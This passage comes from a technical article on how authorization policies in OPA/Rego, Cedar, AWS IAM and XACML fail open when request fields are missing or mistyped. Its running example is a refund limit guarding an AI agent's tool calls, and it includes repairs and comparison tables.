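| `not input.customer.flagged` | Guard stops it | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds |
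| `input.customer.flagged != true` | Guard stops it | Refund proceeds | Guard stops it |
| `input.customer.flagged == false` | Guard stops it | Refund proceeds | Guard stops it |

The last version is the safest. `!= true` would still permit the refund if `flagged` were null, because null and true are different values.

The pattern appears in Micro Focus' *10.5 Example of an OPA Policy Document*, where a pet shop customer may view a pet if `not pet_is_adopted`. A pet with no adoption record would therefore be visible. This does little harm, but the same line in a refund guard would cost money.

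Negation also brings back the guest from the SQL blocklist:

```rego
on_blocklist if input.customer.id in data.blocklist

allow if not on_blocklist
```

A guest has no customer number, so `on_blocklist` is undefined and the refund goes through, as it did with `NOT EXISTS`.

### Every item in an empty order

Suppose the shop refunds an order only if every item in it is returnable. Open Policy Agent offers three ways to write such a condition and leaves the choice to the author. The simplest uses the keyword `every`:

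```rego
allow if {
    every item in input.items { item.returnable == true }
}
```

Another defines a helper rule that looks for an item that can't go back, and negates it:

```rego
has_final_sale if {
    some item in input.items
    item.returnable == false
}

allow if not has_final_sale
```

The remaining option collects the offending items into a set and checks that its size is zero. All three agree on a complete order, but missing data separates them:

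| Order in the request | `every` | Negated helper | Counted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| `items` is an empty list | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds |
| `items` is absent | Guard stops it | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds |
| One item has no `returnable` field | Guard stops it | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds |

The first row is an example of vacuous truth, which the documentation confirms for `every`. Adding the condition `count(input.items) > 0` prevents this. In the other two rows, `every` is safer because it requires each item to pass. The alternatives look for a failing item and find none when the data is missing.

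### Errors in built-in functions

Suppose the agent sends amounts as strings. A request for `"450"` would then exceed the limit, because strings sort above numbers, so the shop converts the amount first:

```rego
deny contains "refund above $500" if to_number(input.amount) > 500
```

This handles `"450"` and `"2400"` correctly. But `to_number` can't convert `"$2,400"`, and by default an error in a built-in function makes the call undefined instead of halting the evaluation. The set stays empty, so the refund proceeds, although the guard would have stopped it without the conversion.

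According to Open Policy Agent, the default keeps one invalid input from stopping the whole policy, and the undefined result "can usually be treated as false". That works in a rule that grants access. The documentation's example grants access only if a login token decodes properly, so a garbled token leads to a refusal. But in a rule that blocks requests, the same error keeps the block from applying.

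A caller can turn on strict built-in errors, an option that makes OPA stop and return an error instead. It is available over HTTP, on the command line and in the Go library, but not for policies compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format for running code. The caller must still treat the error as a refusal, and the option doesn't catch an absent amount, because a missing field isn't a function error. OPA's compiler has a similarly named `--strict` flag, but it only forbids unused imports, arguments and assignments.

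Some of this behaviour appears in Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*, which describes a test suite that the security firm Doyensec built for several engines. Rego failed a test of whether deny rules still hold after a runtime error, two tests on undefined values (one of them about negation), and a test requiring every policy to return an explicit allow or forbid. Teleport paid for the work and its own engine was among those tested, and the article discourages using the suite to compare engines. The failures are still credible because they match OPA's documented defaults, but they don't show how many policies in use are affected.

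### What the caller receives

A caller usually asks for a decision by posting the request to an address such as `/v1/data/refunds/allow`. If the decision is undefined, OPA responds with status 200, the HTTP code for success, and leaves out the `result` field. The example in Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference* is an empty object, `{}`. An HTTP library that raises an exception on error codes therefore raises nothing, and the outcome depends on how the caller reads the response:

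| The caller runs the refund if | `{"result": true}` | `{"result": false}` | `{}` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `response.result === true` | Runs | Stops | Stops |
| `response.result !== false` | Runs | Stops | Runs |

OPA's older webhook interface, which uses addresses beginning with `/v0`, responds to an undefined decision with a 404 error instead. A team that moves from it to the newer interface could unknowingly lose the protection that error provided.

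`default allow := false` prevents the empty response, `{}`, only if OPA has loaded the policy and the caller queries the correct path. A misspelled path also returns `{}` because nothing is defined there.

Callers that request violations run the same risk. A caller that requests the `deny` set receives `{"result": []}` if no rule added anything to the set, and `{}` if the set doesn't exist. Code that tests for "no violations" may accept both. Chef's *opa api*, documentation for a tool that tests infrastructure, includes the check `its('result') { should be nil }`, which passes when the result is empty and would also pass if someone had deleted the policy.

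Newcomers also often forget to wrap their data in the required `input` field, which leaves the policy without any of the fields it reads. The developer anderseknert (2022) reported in *Warn when input attributes is missing in /v1/data body* that OPA then returned an empty response unless the policy had something like a default, and proposed adding a warning. The result is worse for the guard that counts denials, because without `input`, `deny` is empty for every request and OPA returns `{"result": true}`.

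OPA can also translate a policy into a SQL filter, so that a database returns only the rows a user may see. According to Open Policy Agent, a response with no `query` field means that the user may see no rows, while an empty string in that field means that the user may see all of them. Many programs read a missing field as an empty string, and a caller that does so here would give full access to a user who should have none.

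Some callers make the distinction visible. Kestra's *OPA (Open Policy Agent) Evaluate*, a component for automated workflows, reports separately whether OPA returned a result. The Java client from Styra, the company that created Rego, gives the result an optional type, so programmers can see that it may be missing. OPA's own server also has an access policy, and Open Policy Agent's *package types* lists one error message for when that policy is "missing or undefined" and another for an ordinary unauthorized request.

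### Allowing only on positive evidence

The repair is to have the `allow` rule name everything that must be true, so that any missing piece leaves it undefined and the default applies:

```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    is_number(input.amount)
    input.amount <= 500
    input.customer.flagged == false
    count(input.items) > 0
    every item in input.items { item.returnable == true }
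}
```

If the agent omits the amount, the caller must now fill in the order total, as with a NOT NULL column in SQL. The caller must also pass the same amount to the refund tool and run the tool only if `result` is exactly true.

The shop can keep its `deny` set to explain refusals, provided `allow` doesn't depend on the set being empty. Sometimes it has to, for instance when a security team writes blocking rules that apply to many tools. In that case the set needs a rule for the missing amount:

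```rego
amount_known if is_number(input.amount)

deny contains "amount missing or not a number" if not amount_known
```

Here negation as failure makes the guard safer, because failing to establish that the amount is known adds a reason to refuse. The helper rule avoids the risk of writing `not is_number(input.amount)` directly. In that form, an undefined amount can halt the `deny` rule before the negation takes effect, so the rule fails to catch it.

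### Regal and schema checks

Regal, a linter for Rego, reads policies and reports likely mistakes. Styra's *rule assigns default* describes a check that flags a rule for setting `allow` to false when the default already does so. The suggested replacement grants access if the user has the admin role, instead of refusing it if the user lacks the role. A refund guard needs the same pattern. Styra's *trailing default rule* describes a check that flags a default placed after other rules of the same name. The faulty guard that counts denials passes both checks because its default comes first and no other rule sets `allow` to false.

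Schema checks catch a related mistake, a misspelled field in the policy itself. In an example from Open Policy Agent (OPA), a Kubernetes rule is meant to reject container images from outside one trusted registry, but it refers to `input.request.kind.kinds` instead of `input.request.kind.kind`. The misspelled reference is undefined for every request, so OPA returned an empty list of violations for an input with two forbidden images. With a schema, OPA reports the misspelling as an error before it evaluates anything and lists the valid field names.

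That check compares only the policy with the schema, not the requests themselves. If the schema lists `amount` and the policy spells it correctly, the check passes, but a request without an amount still reaches the rules. According to the documentation, users must still validate the input themselves. The check also skips some features of JSON Schema, the standard format for such schemas, including lists of permitted values. It ignores schema files named in a policy's annotations unless someone supplies them with the `--schema` flag.

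To test the request itself, a policy can call `json.match_schema` during evaluation. It returns a pair containing a boolean and a list of errors, and the `allow` rule must require the boolean to be true. The schema must also define `amount` as a number and mark it as required, because JSON Schema treats listed fields as optional by default.

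## Cedar policies that are skipped on error

In Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's agent gateway, reading a missing field raises an error, whereas in Rego it makes the expression undefined. Cedar then discards the whole policy and decides the request using the others. If the discarded policy was the one meant to stop the refund, the refund goes through.

Each Cedar policy begins with `permit` or `forbid`, which makes it a granting rule or a blocking rule. Cedar's security guide gives three rules for combining them:

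- Default deny: the decision is Deny unless some permit evaluates to true.
- Forbid overrides permit: a single forbid that evaluates to true makes the decision Deny.
- Skip on error: the engine ignores any policy that raises an error.

A `forbid` policy is useful as a limit because it applies no matter what other people have permitted. But Cedar skips a policy that errors, so this protection is lost whenever the `forbid` can't read its input.

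### How a forbid drops out

Here is the shop's broad grant, with the $500 limit as an exception, written in Cedar:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };
```

The part in parentheses is the policy's scope, which limits who and what it applies to. `context` holds further details of the request, here the tool's arguments. When the agent requests a refund with no amount, evaluation goes as follows:

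1. The permit has no condition beyond the action, so it is true.
2. The forbid matches the action, looks up `context.input.amount`, finds no such field and raises an error.
3. The engine ignores the forbid.
4. One permit is true and no forbid is, so the decision is Allow, and the shop pays $2,400.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) defines this procedure formally. The engine collects the policies that evaluate to true, and allows the request if the collection contains at least one permit and no forbid. A policy that raises an error has no value, so it never enters the collection. Cutler and colleagues gave a machine-checkable proof that Cedar denies a request whenever any forbid evaluates to true. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover a forbid that raises an error, because that forbid has not evaluated to true.

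In Cedar, an empty string or `"$2,400"` has the same effect as an absent amount, because comparing a string with a number using `>` raises an error. In Rego, strings sort above numbers, so the blocking rule stopped both. Cutler and colleagues considered adding null to Cedar but decided not to repeat that "billion dollar mistake", so the caller must drop a null amount from the request or replace it.

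The `==` operator returns false instead of raising an error when it compares values of different types. A forbid policy with the condition `context.customer.flagged == true` therefore has no effect if the caller sends the string `"true"`, and no error records the mismatch.

A missing field can also disable a limit that doesn't depend on it. Suppose the shop combines two reasons for refusal in one policy:

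```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.customer.flagged || context.input.amount > 500 };
```

Consider a Cedar policy that forbids a refund if `flagged` is true or the amount is above 500, with the conditions joined by `||` in that order. If `flagged` is absent, the error occurs before Cedar checks the amount, so Cedar skips the forbid and a $2,400 refund goes through. With the conditions swapped, `||` stops as soon as it finds that the amount is above 500, and the forbid works. In SQL, unknown OR true is true in either order. Writing a separate forbid for each condition is safer because an error in one Cedar policy doesn't affect the evaluation of another.

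### The admin network

The engineer Ian McKay described a case of this in One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a post on his blog. A broad permit lets anyone connect to any endpoint. A forbid then blocks connections to the administrators' endpoint, with one exception:

```cedar
unless { context.viaAdminNetwork == true }
```

The application sets `viaAdminNetwork` to true for calls from the admin network. For other calls it leaves the field out instead of setting it to false.

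| `viaAdminNetwork` | The forbid | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| true | Does not apply | Allow |
| false | Applies | Deny |
| Absent | Raises an error, and the engine ignores it | Allow |

This application never sends false, so the forbid policy never blocks anyone. A developer who tested the policy by setting the field to false would see the request denied and conclude that the policy worked.

McKay's repair uses `has`, Cedar's presence test:

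```cedar
unless { context has viaAdminNetwork && context.viaAdminNetwork == true }
```

When the field is absent, `has` returns false and `&&` stops without reading the field. The exception doesn't hold, so the forbid applies and the decision is Deny. McKay also suggests that the application always set the field, which makes its input predictable.

Another of his examples shows how an error can stay hidden. A policy permits logins from the primary site, or from anywhere if the user is a special emergency account, but its author has misspelled the attribute that marks such accounts. Normally the first condition is true, so `||` never evaluates the misspelled attribute. The policy fails only when the primary site is down and someone needs the emergency account. The error blocks a login here because the policy is a permit, but the same misspelling in a forbid could let someone in.

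### Why skip and not deny

Cutler and colleagues include skipping in their algorithm without arguing for it there, but the way Cedar's designers expected people to use the language suggests a reason. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* describes PhotoFlash, an imaginary site that stores each user's sharing choices as permits and has a forbid that keeps other users away from photos tagged "private". The forbid applies to every request, so if an error meant Deny, one misspelled attribute in its condition could shut down the whole site. If Cedar skips the forbid instead, the site stays up, but any friend can see a private receipt that its owner accidentally shared with them.

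Skipping also prevents one author's mistakes from affecting other users. For applications that evaluate policies written by their users, Cedar's security guide states that no policy can affect the evaluation of another. If an error resulted in Deny, a user who could add only permit policies might block other people's requests by adding a faulty one.

These are good reasons to skip a faulty permit, since the result is at worst a refusal. They are weaker for a forbid, whose author wanted certain requests stopped. Cedar could instead treat an error as false in a permit and true in a forbid. A faulty permit would still not block requests that other policies allow, and a refund request with no amount would be denied. The misspelled PhotoFlash forbid would still take down the site, though its operators would notice at once.

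Cerbos, another policy engine, used to treat every error as false. Cerbos (2026) announced in its July release notes that the next version would treat an error in a DENY rule as true, and warned that this would break policies relying on the old behaviour. The August release has a "strict evaluation mode", which denies the affected action when any condition raises an error, whether the rule grants or blocks access. Olivier (2026), in *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0*, describes the mode as turning silent errors into explicit denials. An error in a shared variable denies only the actions whose conditions refer to it, which limits the loss of availability.

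Cedar's developers know about this risk. In June 2023 they discussed whether to ban stray spaces inside the names of users and groups. An accepted Cedar design proposal rejects a ban within policies because an existing forbid policy with such a typo would start to raise errors, the engine would skip it, and "the system could fail open". The developers banned the spaces only in names that applications handle as separate strings, and did not change the skip-on-error behavior.

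An application can make up for this itself. Along with its decision, Cedar returns diagnostics that list any policies that raised errors, and McKay suggests that developers might override an Allow that comes with errors:

```
run the tool only if decision == Allow and errors is empty
```

This refuses some legitimate requests, for example when one permit is true and another raises an error. Cedar limits these refusals by checking a policy's scope before its conditions, so a broken policy whose scope names the email tool raises no error on a refund request.

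### Schemas and the `has` operator

Cedar's main defence against errors is to find them before the policy runs. The slides for AWS's *Verification Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) state that the engine ignores a policy with an error, and the next slide covers preventing errors through validation.

Validation compares policies with a schema, which lists the actions, the kinds of user and resource, and the fields that each request may contain. The shop's schema might describe the refund amount like this:

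```json
"amount": { "type": "Long", "required": false }
```

`Long` is Cedar's integer type, and `"required": false` makes the field optional. Given this schema, the validator rejects the forbid with the condition `context.input.amount > 500`, because it reads an optional field without testing for it. According to Cedar's documentation on validation, the test belongs on the left of an `&&`:

```cedar
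context.input has amount && context.input.amount > 500
```

The validator works through the expression from left to right. Cutler and colleagues describe how it records that `amount` is available if the `has` test succeeds, and uses that record to check the right side of the `&&`, which the engine evaluates only if the left side is true. The validator still reports an error if the `has` test is for some other field.

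It also reports misspelled names and comparisons between a string and a number, either of which would otherwise disable a forbid permanently. If the shop had typed `context.input.amuont`, the policy would raise an error on every refund and never block one. Cedar's documentation says it can be "frustrating" when a policy isn't behaving as expected, but users probably wouldn't be frustrated by a forbid that blocks nothing, because it doesn't stop their requests.

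However, validation is optional, and the Cedar engine will evaluate a policy that fails validation or was never validated. Cedar's operator reference contrasts this with Java, which won't run a program that fails its type check.

### What the proof guarantees and assumes

Cutler and colleagues proved a theorem they call validation soundness. If a policy passes validation against a schema, evaluating it always produces a value rather than one of the errors that validation covers. This holds as long as the request and its data conform to the schema and the data includes every user or resource the policy refers to.

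They proved this for a model of Cedar written in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. Applications run a separate engine written in Rust. The developers compare the engine with the model by giving both the same random inputs, which had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs by the time of the paper.

The condition that requests conform to the schema matters most for missing input, because Cedar doesn't check it during authorization. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a policy that permits anything to an employee who is named "superuser" or has a job level above 8. The schema requires a name and an integer job level, and the policy passes validation. Then a request arrives for an employee called Rick, whose record has `firstName` instead of `name` and "admin" as his job level. Evaluation fails on the missing name. If the name is corrected, it fails on the job level, since "admin"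 isn't a number.

This policy is a permit, so Rick gets no access from it when Cedar skips it. A forbid with the same conditions would also be skipped, and would then fail to block the request. Making the refund amount a required field therefore doesn't protect the shop by itself. The validator would accept a forbid that tests `context.input.amount > 500` without a `has` test, but if a call omitted the amount anyway, the forbid would raise an error and the refund would go through. Cedar provides functions that check a request and its data against the schema, but the application has to call them and refuse the request if a check fails.

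Three kinds of error can occur even when the request conforms:

- Integer overflow. A sum that doesn't fit in 64 bits raises an error, so a forbid on `amount + shipping` drops out if the total is too large.
- Missing entities. An entity is a record that the application supplies about a user, group or resource. Reading a field of an entity that it didn't supply raises an error.
- Badly formed IP addresses and decimal numbers. This can happen only if someone has turned off the validator's strict mode.

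Missing entities are the cause of error most likely to affect a guard. Suppose the shop has a forbid policy for customers it has flagged, with the condition `principal.flagged`. If its program times out while fetching a flagged customer's record and asks for a decision without it, the forbid policy raises an error, Cedar skips it, and the customer gets the refund. Cedar's check on requests doesn't catch this, because it doesn't confirm that entities exist.

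Adding `principal has flagged &&` removes the error, but `has` returns false for an entity that doesn't exist, so the forbid still doesn't apply. Group membership tests behave the same way. Cutler and colleagues describe TinyTodo, a to-do list application that permits any user to create a list but forbids interns from doing so. Under their evaluation rules, the membership test `in` returns false when the user's record is missing, so an intern whose record the application failed to load could create a list, and Cedar would report no error. Cutler and colleagues explain that Cedar is "generally forgiving" about missing entities to minimize the data an application must supply. A permit can avoid the problem by requiring `principal has flagged && principal.flagged == false`.

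### A valid policy that still pays

A developer whose forbid fails validation will probably add the test that Cedar's documentation recommends:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input has amount && context.input.amount > 500 };
```

This version passes. When the amount is absent, `has` returns false, so the forbid doesn't apply, the broad permit does, and the shop pays $2,400 as before. The new version is worse in one respect. It produces no error, so the diagnostics are empty, and a caller that overrides any Allow accompanied by errors won't override this one.

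Some policy authors want this behavior. Another of Cedar's design proposals quotes a forbid policy from a sample document-sharing application. The policy blocks everyone but the owner from accessing a private resource. It covers every kind of resource, so it first checks that `owner` and `isPrivate` exist, and the proposal describes it as a "no-op" for resources without them. That is reasonable for a folder that can't be private, but the policy also treats a document that has lost its `isPrivate` field as public.

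For the refund limit, the safest policy permits only what the shop wants to allow, and replaces the broad permit:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input has amount && context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

Sometimes the broad permit has to stay, perhaps because another team maintains it. The forbid can then block everything except a known, small amount:

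```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context.input has amount && context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The table compares the four versions when `amount` is optional in the schema and the caller doesn't check requests against it.

| Policies | Passes validation | Amount absent | Amount is `"$2,400"` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad permit, `forbid when amount > 500` | No | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds |
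| Broad permit, `forbid when has amount && amount > 500` | Yes | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds |
| Broad permit, `forbid unless has amount && amount <= 500` | Yes | Guard stops it | Refund proceeds |
| `permit when has amount && amount <= 500` | Yes | Guard stops it | Guard stops it |

The `forbid unless` version does not block the string because `has` checks only that the field exists. The comparison then raises an error, and Cedar skips the forbid policy. Cedar has no equivalent of Rego's `is_number`, since its `is` operator tests the types of entities, not ordinary values. Anyone who uses this version must therefore have the caller check each request against the schema.

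The conditional permit stops both calls, but only while no other permit covers refunds. If a colleague later adds "administrators may use every tool", the gap reopens for administrators. Combining the conditional permit with the `forbid unless` protects against a missing amount even then.

Cedar's developers also built an analysis tool that translates two sets of policies into formulas and searches for a request that one set allows and the other denies. Given the two validated forbids, each with the broad permit, it should find the refund with no amount. It searches only requests that conform to the schema, so it would not find the string.

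### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS's gateway uses Cedar through a service called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. The service left preview on March 3, 2026, and can translate rules written in ordinary language into Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the service generates the schema from the gateway's list of tools, with one action for each tool and a typed field for each of the tool's parameters. Policies must validate against that schema, so a misspelled parameter can't silently disable a `forbid` policy. An integer parameter becomes a `Long`, while one declared as a general number becomes a `Decimal`, which the `>` operator doesn't accept.

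The page doesn't say how the service treats optional parameters, but a refund limit written as an exception to a broad permit is unsafe either way. If the schema marks the amount as optional, the policy author must add a `has` test and may well write a forbid that passes validation but still allows a refund when the amount is missing. If the schema marks the amount as required, the author can read it without a test, and a call that omits it causes an error that makes Cedar skip the forbid, unless the gateway rejects the call first.

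AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a pair of policies that show the second possibility. One permits refunds below $500. The other forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, using this condition:

```cedar
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
         < context.system.now }
```

AWS uses the pair to show that the order of evaluation doesn't matter, and concludes that any refund issued after 90 days "will also be denied". That is true if the call includes the order date. Under Cedar's rules, a $450 refund with no `orderDate` makes the forbid raise an error, so Cedar skips it and the permit allows the refund however old the order is. A missing refund amount doesn't cause this problem, because the amount limit is in the permit. The post doesn't describe what the gateway does when a policy raises an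 error, so developers should assume that Cedar's rules apply unless they have tested it.

A further example in the post permits bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order's product types include limited editions or seasonal specials. If the product types are missing, the permit raises an error and the customer gets no discount. But suppose an author adds a presence test to the exception:

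```cedar
unless { context.input has productTypes &&
         context.input.productTypes.containsAny(
             ["limited_edition", "seasonal_specials"]) }
```

Adding `has` makes the exception false when the product types field is missing, so the permit applies and the discount is granted, whereas the earlier error safely blocked it. The `has` test belongs in the permit's `when` clause, where a missing field prevents the permit from applying. All of these versions grant the discount when the list of product types is empty, because it contains no limited editions.

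AWS also runs the analysis tool on policies when authors generate them or attach them to a gateway. One of its checks flags policies that allow every call to a tool, which usually means they are too permissive. This check could catch the broad refund permit. The tool would have less to report about the forbid with the `has` test, since that policy is consistent and blocks some refunds.

### Cedar Authorization in Strands Agents

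The Cedar component in the Strands Agents framework runs inside the agent's process instead of at a gateway. Developers can pass it their tool definitions, which it uses to generate a schema and validate the policies. Classmethod notes that without these definitions, the component checks only the syntax and misses a misspelled field in a forbid policy.

The developer can give the component a principal resolver, which identifies the user, and a context enricher, which adds details such as the user's role. The component denies every tool when the resolver finds no user. But if the developer supplies no resolver, the component treats everyone as the same anonymous user, and a policy that permits any principal covers them.

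According to Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, a setting called `on_error` determines what happens when one of these functions fails:

| `on_error` | Result when the resolver or enricher fails |
|---|---|
| `throw` (the default) | The error passes to the program that called the agent |
| `deny` | The component denies the tool call |
| `proceed` | The tool runs |

With `proceed`, a timeout while the enricher fetches a customer's record is enough to let the refund through. Classmethod recommends `deny` for authorization.

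The setting doesn't affect failures in Cedar itself. Strands Agents' documentation states that engine failures, including "malformed policies" and "evaluation errors", always lead to a denial, but it doesn't explain whether a policy that Cedar skipped counts as an evaluation error. In that case, Cedar returns a normal Allow and lists the error in the diagnostics. The component can deny the call if it reads the diagnostics, but the refund proceeds if it reacts only when the engine fails to return a decision. *strands.vended_interventions.cedar.cedar_authorization*, Strands Agents' technical reference for the component, describes `on_error` as covering exceptions in the developer's functions and doesn't mention skipped policies. Classmethod also states that evaluation errors lead to a denial, but none of its published tests includes a policy that raises one.

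Developers can test their own version with a broad permit, a forbid that reads an optional argument without `has`, and a harmless tool call that omits the argument. They should leave out the tool definitions, because validation might reject the forbid before the call is evaluated. A test with only permits would not help, because the call would be denied under either reading.

Strands Agents' advice on deployment environments avoids the problem. Its example permits a deployment tool only if the environment is "staging" or "dev", and the enricher fills in "unknown" when nobody has set one. Since "unknown" isn't on the list, the component denies the call. If the developer permitted the tool everywhere and denied it in "production", a call with no environment would go ahead without an error, because "unknown" isn't "production". Calls from environments named "Production", "prod" or "prod-us-east-1"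 would also go ahead.

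## Missing attributes in AWS IAM and XACML

AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM) had a policy language for AWS's own cloud services long before Cedar. When a field is missing, an IAM condition still evaluates to true or false, depending on the operator, rather than raising an error or producing a third truth value. An IAM policy is a JSON document made up of statements, each with the effect Allow (a granting rule) or Deny (a blocking rule). AWS refuses a request that no statement allows, and a Deny that applies overrides every Allow.

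### Missing keys in IAM conditions

When a request arrives, AWS gathers facts about it, such as who sent it and from which network. Each fact has a name, called a condition key, and many keys are present only in some requests. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives the result of each kind of condition when its key is absent, which affects whether AWS allows the request.

| Condition | Result when the key is absent | In an Allow statement | In a Deny statement |
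|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operator (`StringEquals`, `Bool`, `NumericLessThan`) | False | No grant | Fails open |
| Negated operator (`StringNotEquals`, `ArnNotLike`) | True | Fails open | Denies |
| Any operator ending in `IfExists` | True | Fails open | Denies |
| Any operator beginning with `ForAllValues` | True | Fails open | Denies |
| `Null` set to `true` ("the key is absent") | True | Grants, as written | Denies |
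| `Null` set to `false` ("the key is present") | False | No grant | Does not apply, as written |

A Deny statement that doesn't apply grants nothing, so it fails open only if another statement allows the action. The `Null` rows differ from the others because the policy author tests for a missing attribute, and the test returns the correct result.

The first two rows match the two-valued version of SQL that Libkin and Peterfreund proposed, in which a comparison with NULL is false and its negation is true. They also show how to write a safe Deny, which is to name the acceptable value and negate it. In an example from AWS, a storage bucket accepts uploads only from one private network or from an AWS service:

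```json
"Effect": "Deny",
"Condition": {
  "StringNotEqualsIfExists": { "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-111bbb22" },
  "BoolIfExists": { "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false" }
}
```

An upload from the public internet has no `aws:SourceVpc` key, so the first condition is true. It would be true even without the `IfExists` suffix, because `StringNotEquals` is also true when the key is absent. The second condition needs the suffix because anonymous requests have no `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` key, and a plain `Bool` would be false for them. The Deny applies only when both conditions are true, so without the suffix it would not apply to anonymous requests.

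A developer who translates such a policy into Cedar should not copy the comparison, because Cedar would skip a `forbid` with the condition `context.sourceVpc != "vpc-111bbb22"` when the field is absent. The rule would then fail open, although it fails closed in IAM.

AWS introduced `IfExists` for cases where a key doesn't apply. Its documentation gives the example of a policy that should let users launch three families of virtual server. Launching a server also requires access to a disk image, a key pair and a security group, none of which has an instance type. With `StringLike`, the condition is false for those resources, so the user can't launch anything. The condition is true for them with `StringLikeIfExists`, which still limits the server to the three families. The missing value is normal and harmless here, as it is for the product with no discounted price in SQL.

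An ordinary operator in a Deny can be right for the same reason. One AWS policy uses `NumericLessThan` on `ec2:RoleDelivery` to deny requests whose credentials came from version 1 of the EC2 instance metadata service, which is older and less strict than version 2. AWS notes that the statement has no effect on requests signed with other credentials, which is intended because the rule is only about credentials from EC2 instances. The table doesn't show whether a missing attribute means that a request is exempt or that it wasn't checked.

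`ForAllValues` is for keys that hold several values, and requires all of them to match. It is true for an absent key by vacuous truth, and also for an empty one. AWS's example allows anyone to create a log source if every resource named in the request is on a list. A request that names no resources would satisfy it. The repair is to add a presence test to the same Allow statement:

```json
"Null": { "logs:LogGeneratingResourceArns": "false" }
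```

The AWS documentation is inconsistent about whether `ForAllValues` matches when the key is absent. The text and a table for `ForAllValues:ArnLike` show a match, but a table for `ForAllValues:StringNotLike` shows no match. The second table belongs to a Deny meant to block access to storage outside certain parts of an organization, so if there were no match, the Deny would not block the request. The table is probably wrong, because its other two rows also contradict the operator's definition, and reversing all three results would make them agree with it. Even so, anyone who depends on such a Deny should test it with the key absent.

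### The multi-factor key

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, usually a code from a phone. Many companies want AWS to refuse dangerous actions from anyone who hasn't used it. AWS's example policy *Amazon EC2* allows every action on virtual servers, then denies stopping or terminating one without MFA. Like the shop's refund policy, it grants broad permission with an exception.

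The obvious exception denies the request if `aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent` is false. This key can be true, false or missing, although its name suggests that it is always present. AWS includes it only when the requester uses temporary credentials, which the AWS website creates in the background when people sign in. Scripts and command-line tools often use long-term access keys instead, and requests made with those keys don't include the MFA key.

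| Requester's credentials | MFA key | Deny, `Bool` false | Deny, `BoolIfExists` false | Allow, `Bool` true | Allow, `BoolIfExists` true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, with MFA | true | Proceeds | Proceeds | Grants | Grants |
| Temporary, without MFA | false | Denies | Denies | No grant | No grant |
| Access key | Absent | Proceeds | Denies | No grant | Grants |

The two faulty cells are in the last row. With the plain `Bool` in the Deny, the comparison is false for a request made with an access key, so the Deny doesn't apply and the broad grant allows the request. According to an AWS support article, users of the website have to enter an MFA code, while users of the command line get access without one. An administrator who tested the policy only in a browser would think it worked.

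AWS labels the `Bool` version "not recommended" and tells customers to use `BoolIfExists` in the Deny instead. AWS warns that this change can break scripts that use access keys, which is unavoidable because those scripts make the requests that the `Bool` version let through.

The repair is unsafe in an Allow statement, where `BoolIfExists` set to `true` grants access to anyone whose request lacks the key. AWS's visual policy editor generates this combination when an administrator ticks "MFA required". According to AWS, the setting requires MFA for the website but permits programmatic access without it, which few people would guess from the label.

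*IAM role MFA 강제하는 Policy의 결함 조치*, a Korean blog post by runjivu, describes finding and fixing the same fault in a company's policy for enforcing MFA. The policy controlled who could take on a role, which is a set of permissions that a user borrows temporarily. Because it used `BoolIfExists`, it blocked users whose MFA key was false but accepted users who connected directly with an access key.

In an Allow statement, the plain `Bool` condition set to `true` is correct, and AWS's *Secure API access with MFA* recommends it for verifying that a user authenticated with MFA. An example in AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* lets users remove their own MFA device if they used MFA within the last hour, by requiring `aws:MultiFactorAuthAge` to be at most 3,600 seconds. A user who authenticated with MFA 2,800 seconds ago passes, but a user with an access key has no such value and is not granted permission.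 A Deny for ages above 3,600 seconds would not block the user with the access key.

Presence tests alone don't solve the problem. An Allow with `Null` set to `false` grants access to everyone with temporary credentials, including people who didn't use MFA, because the MFA condition key is present and holds false. By AWS's definition of `Null`, a Deny with `Null` set to `true` blocks requests made with long-term access keys but doesn't block temporary credentials without MFA. AWS warns against this Deny too, but says it "behaves the same way" as the faulty `Bool` version, which actually does the reverse. A Deny with `BoolIfExists` blocks both kinds of request.

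### XACML's four decisions

IAM reduces a missing key to true or false before anyone can notice it. XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, can keep a record that something was missing and report it to the caller. The current version is OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), and OASIS is a body that publishes technical standards. In February 2026 it released a draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), which no longer depends on the XML format but keeps the same four decisions:

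- Permit.
- Deny.
- NotApplicable, when no rule covers the request.
- Indeterminate, when the engine could not evaluate the policy.

Default deny handles NotApplicable results, and failing closed handles Indeterminate ones. Most of the other languages discussed so far don't let the caller tell the two apart.

An XACML rule has an effect (Permit or Deny), a target that describes the requests it covers, and an optional condition. A policy has its own target, a group of rules, and a combining algorithm that turns the rules' results into one decision. A request contains facts called attributes. An attribute can have several values, so looking one up returns a collection called a bag.

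If the attribute is absent, the lookup returns an empty bag when its `MustBePresent` flag is false (the default) and Indeterminate when the flag is true. An empty bag is an ordinary value, and its effect depends on the function that receives it.

Suppose the shop writes its broad grant as a Permit rule, adds a Deny rule for amounts above $500, and combines them so that Deny overrides Permit. The agent then requests a refund without specifying an amount.

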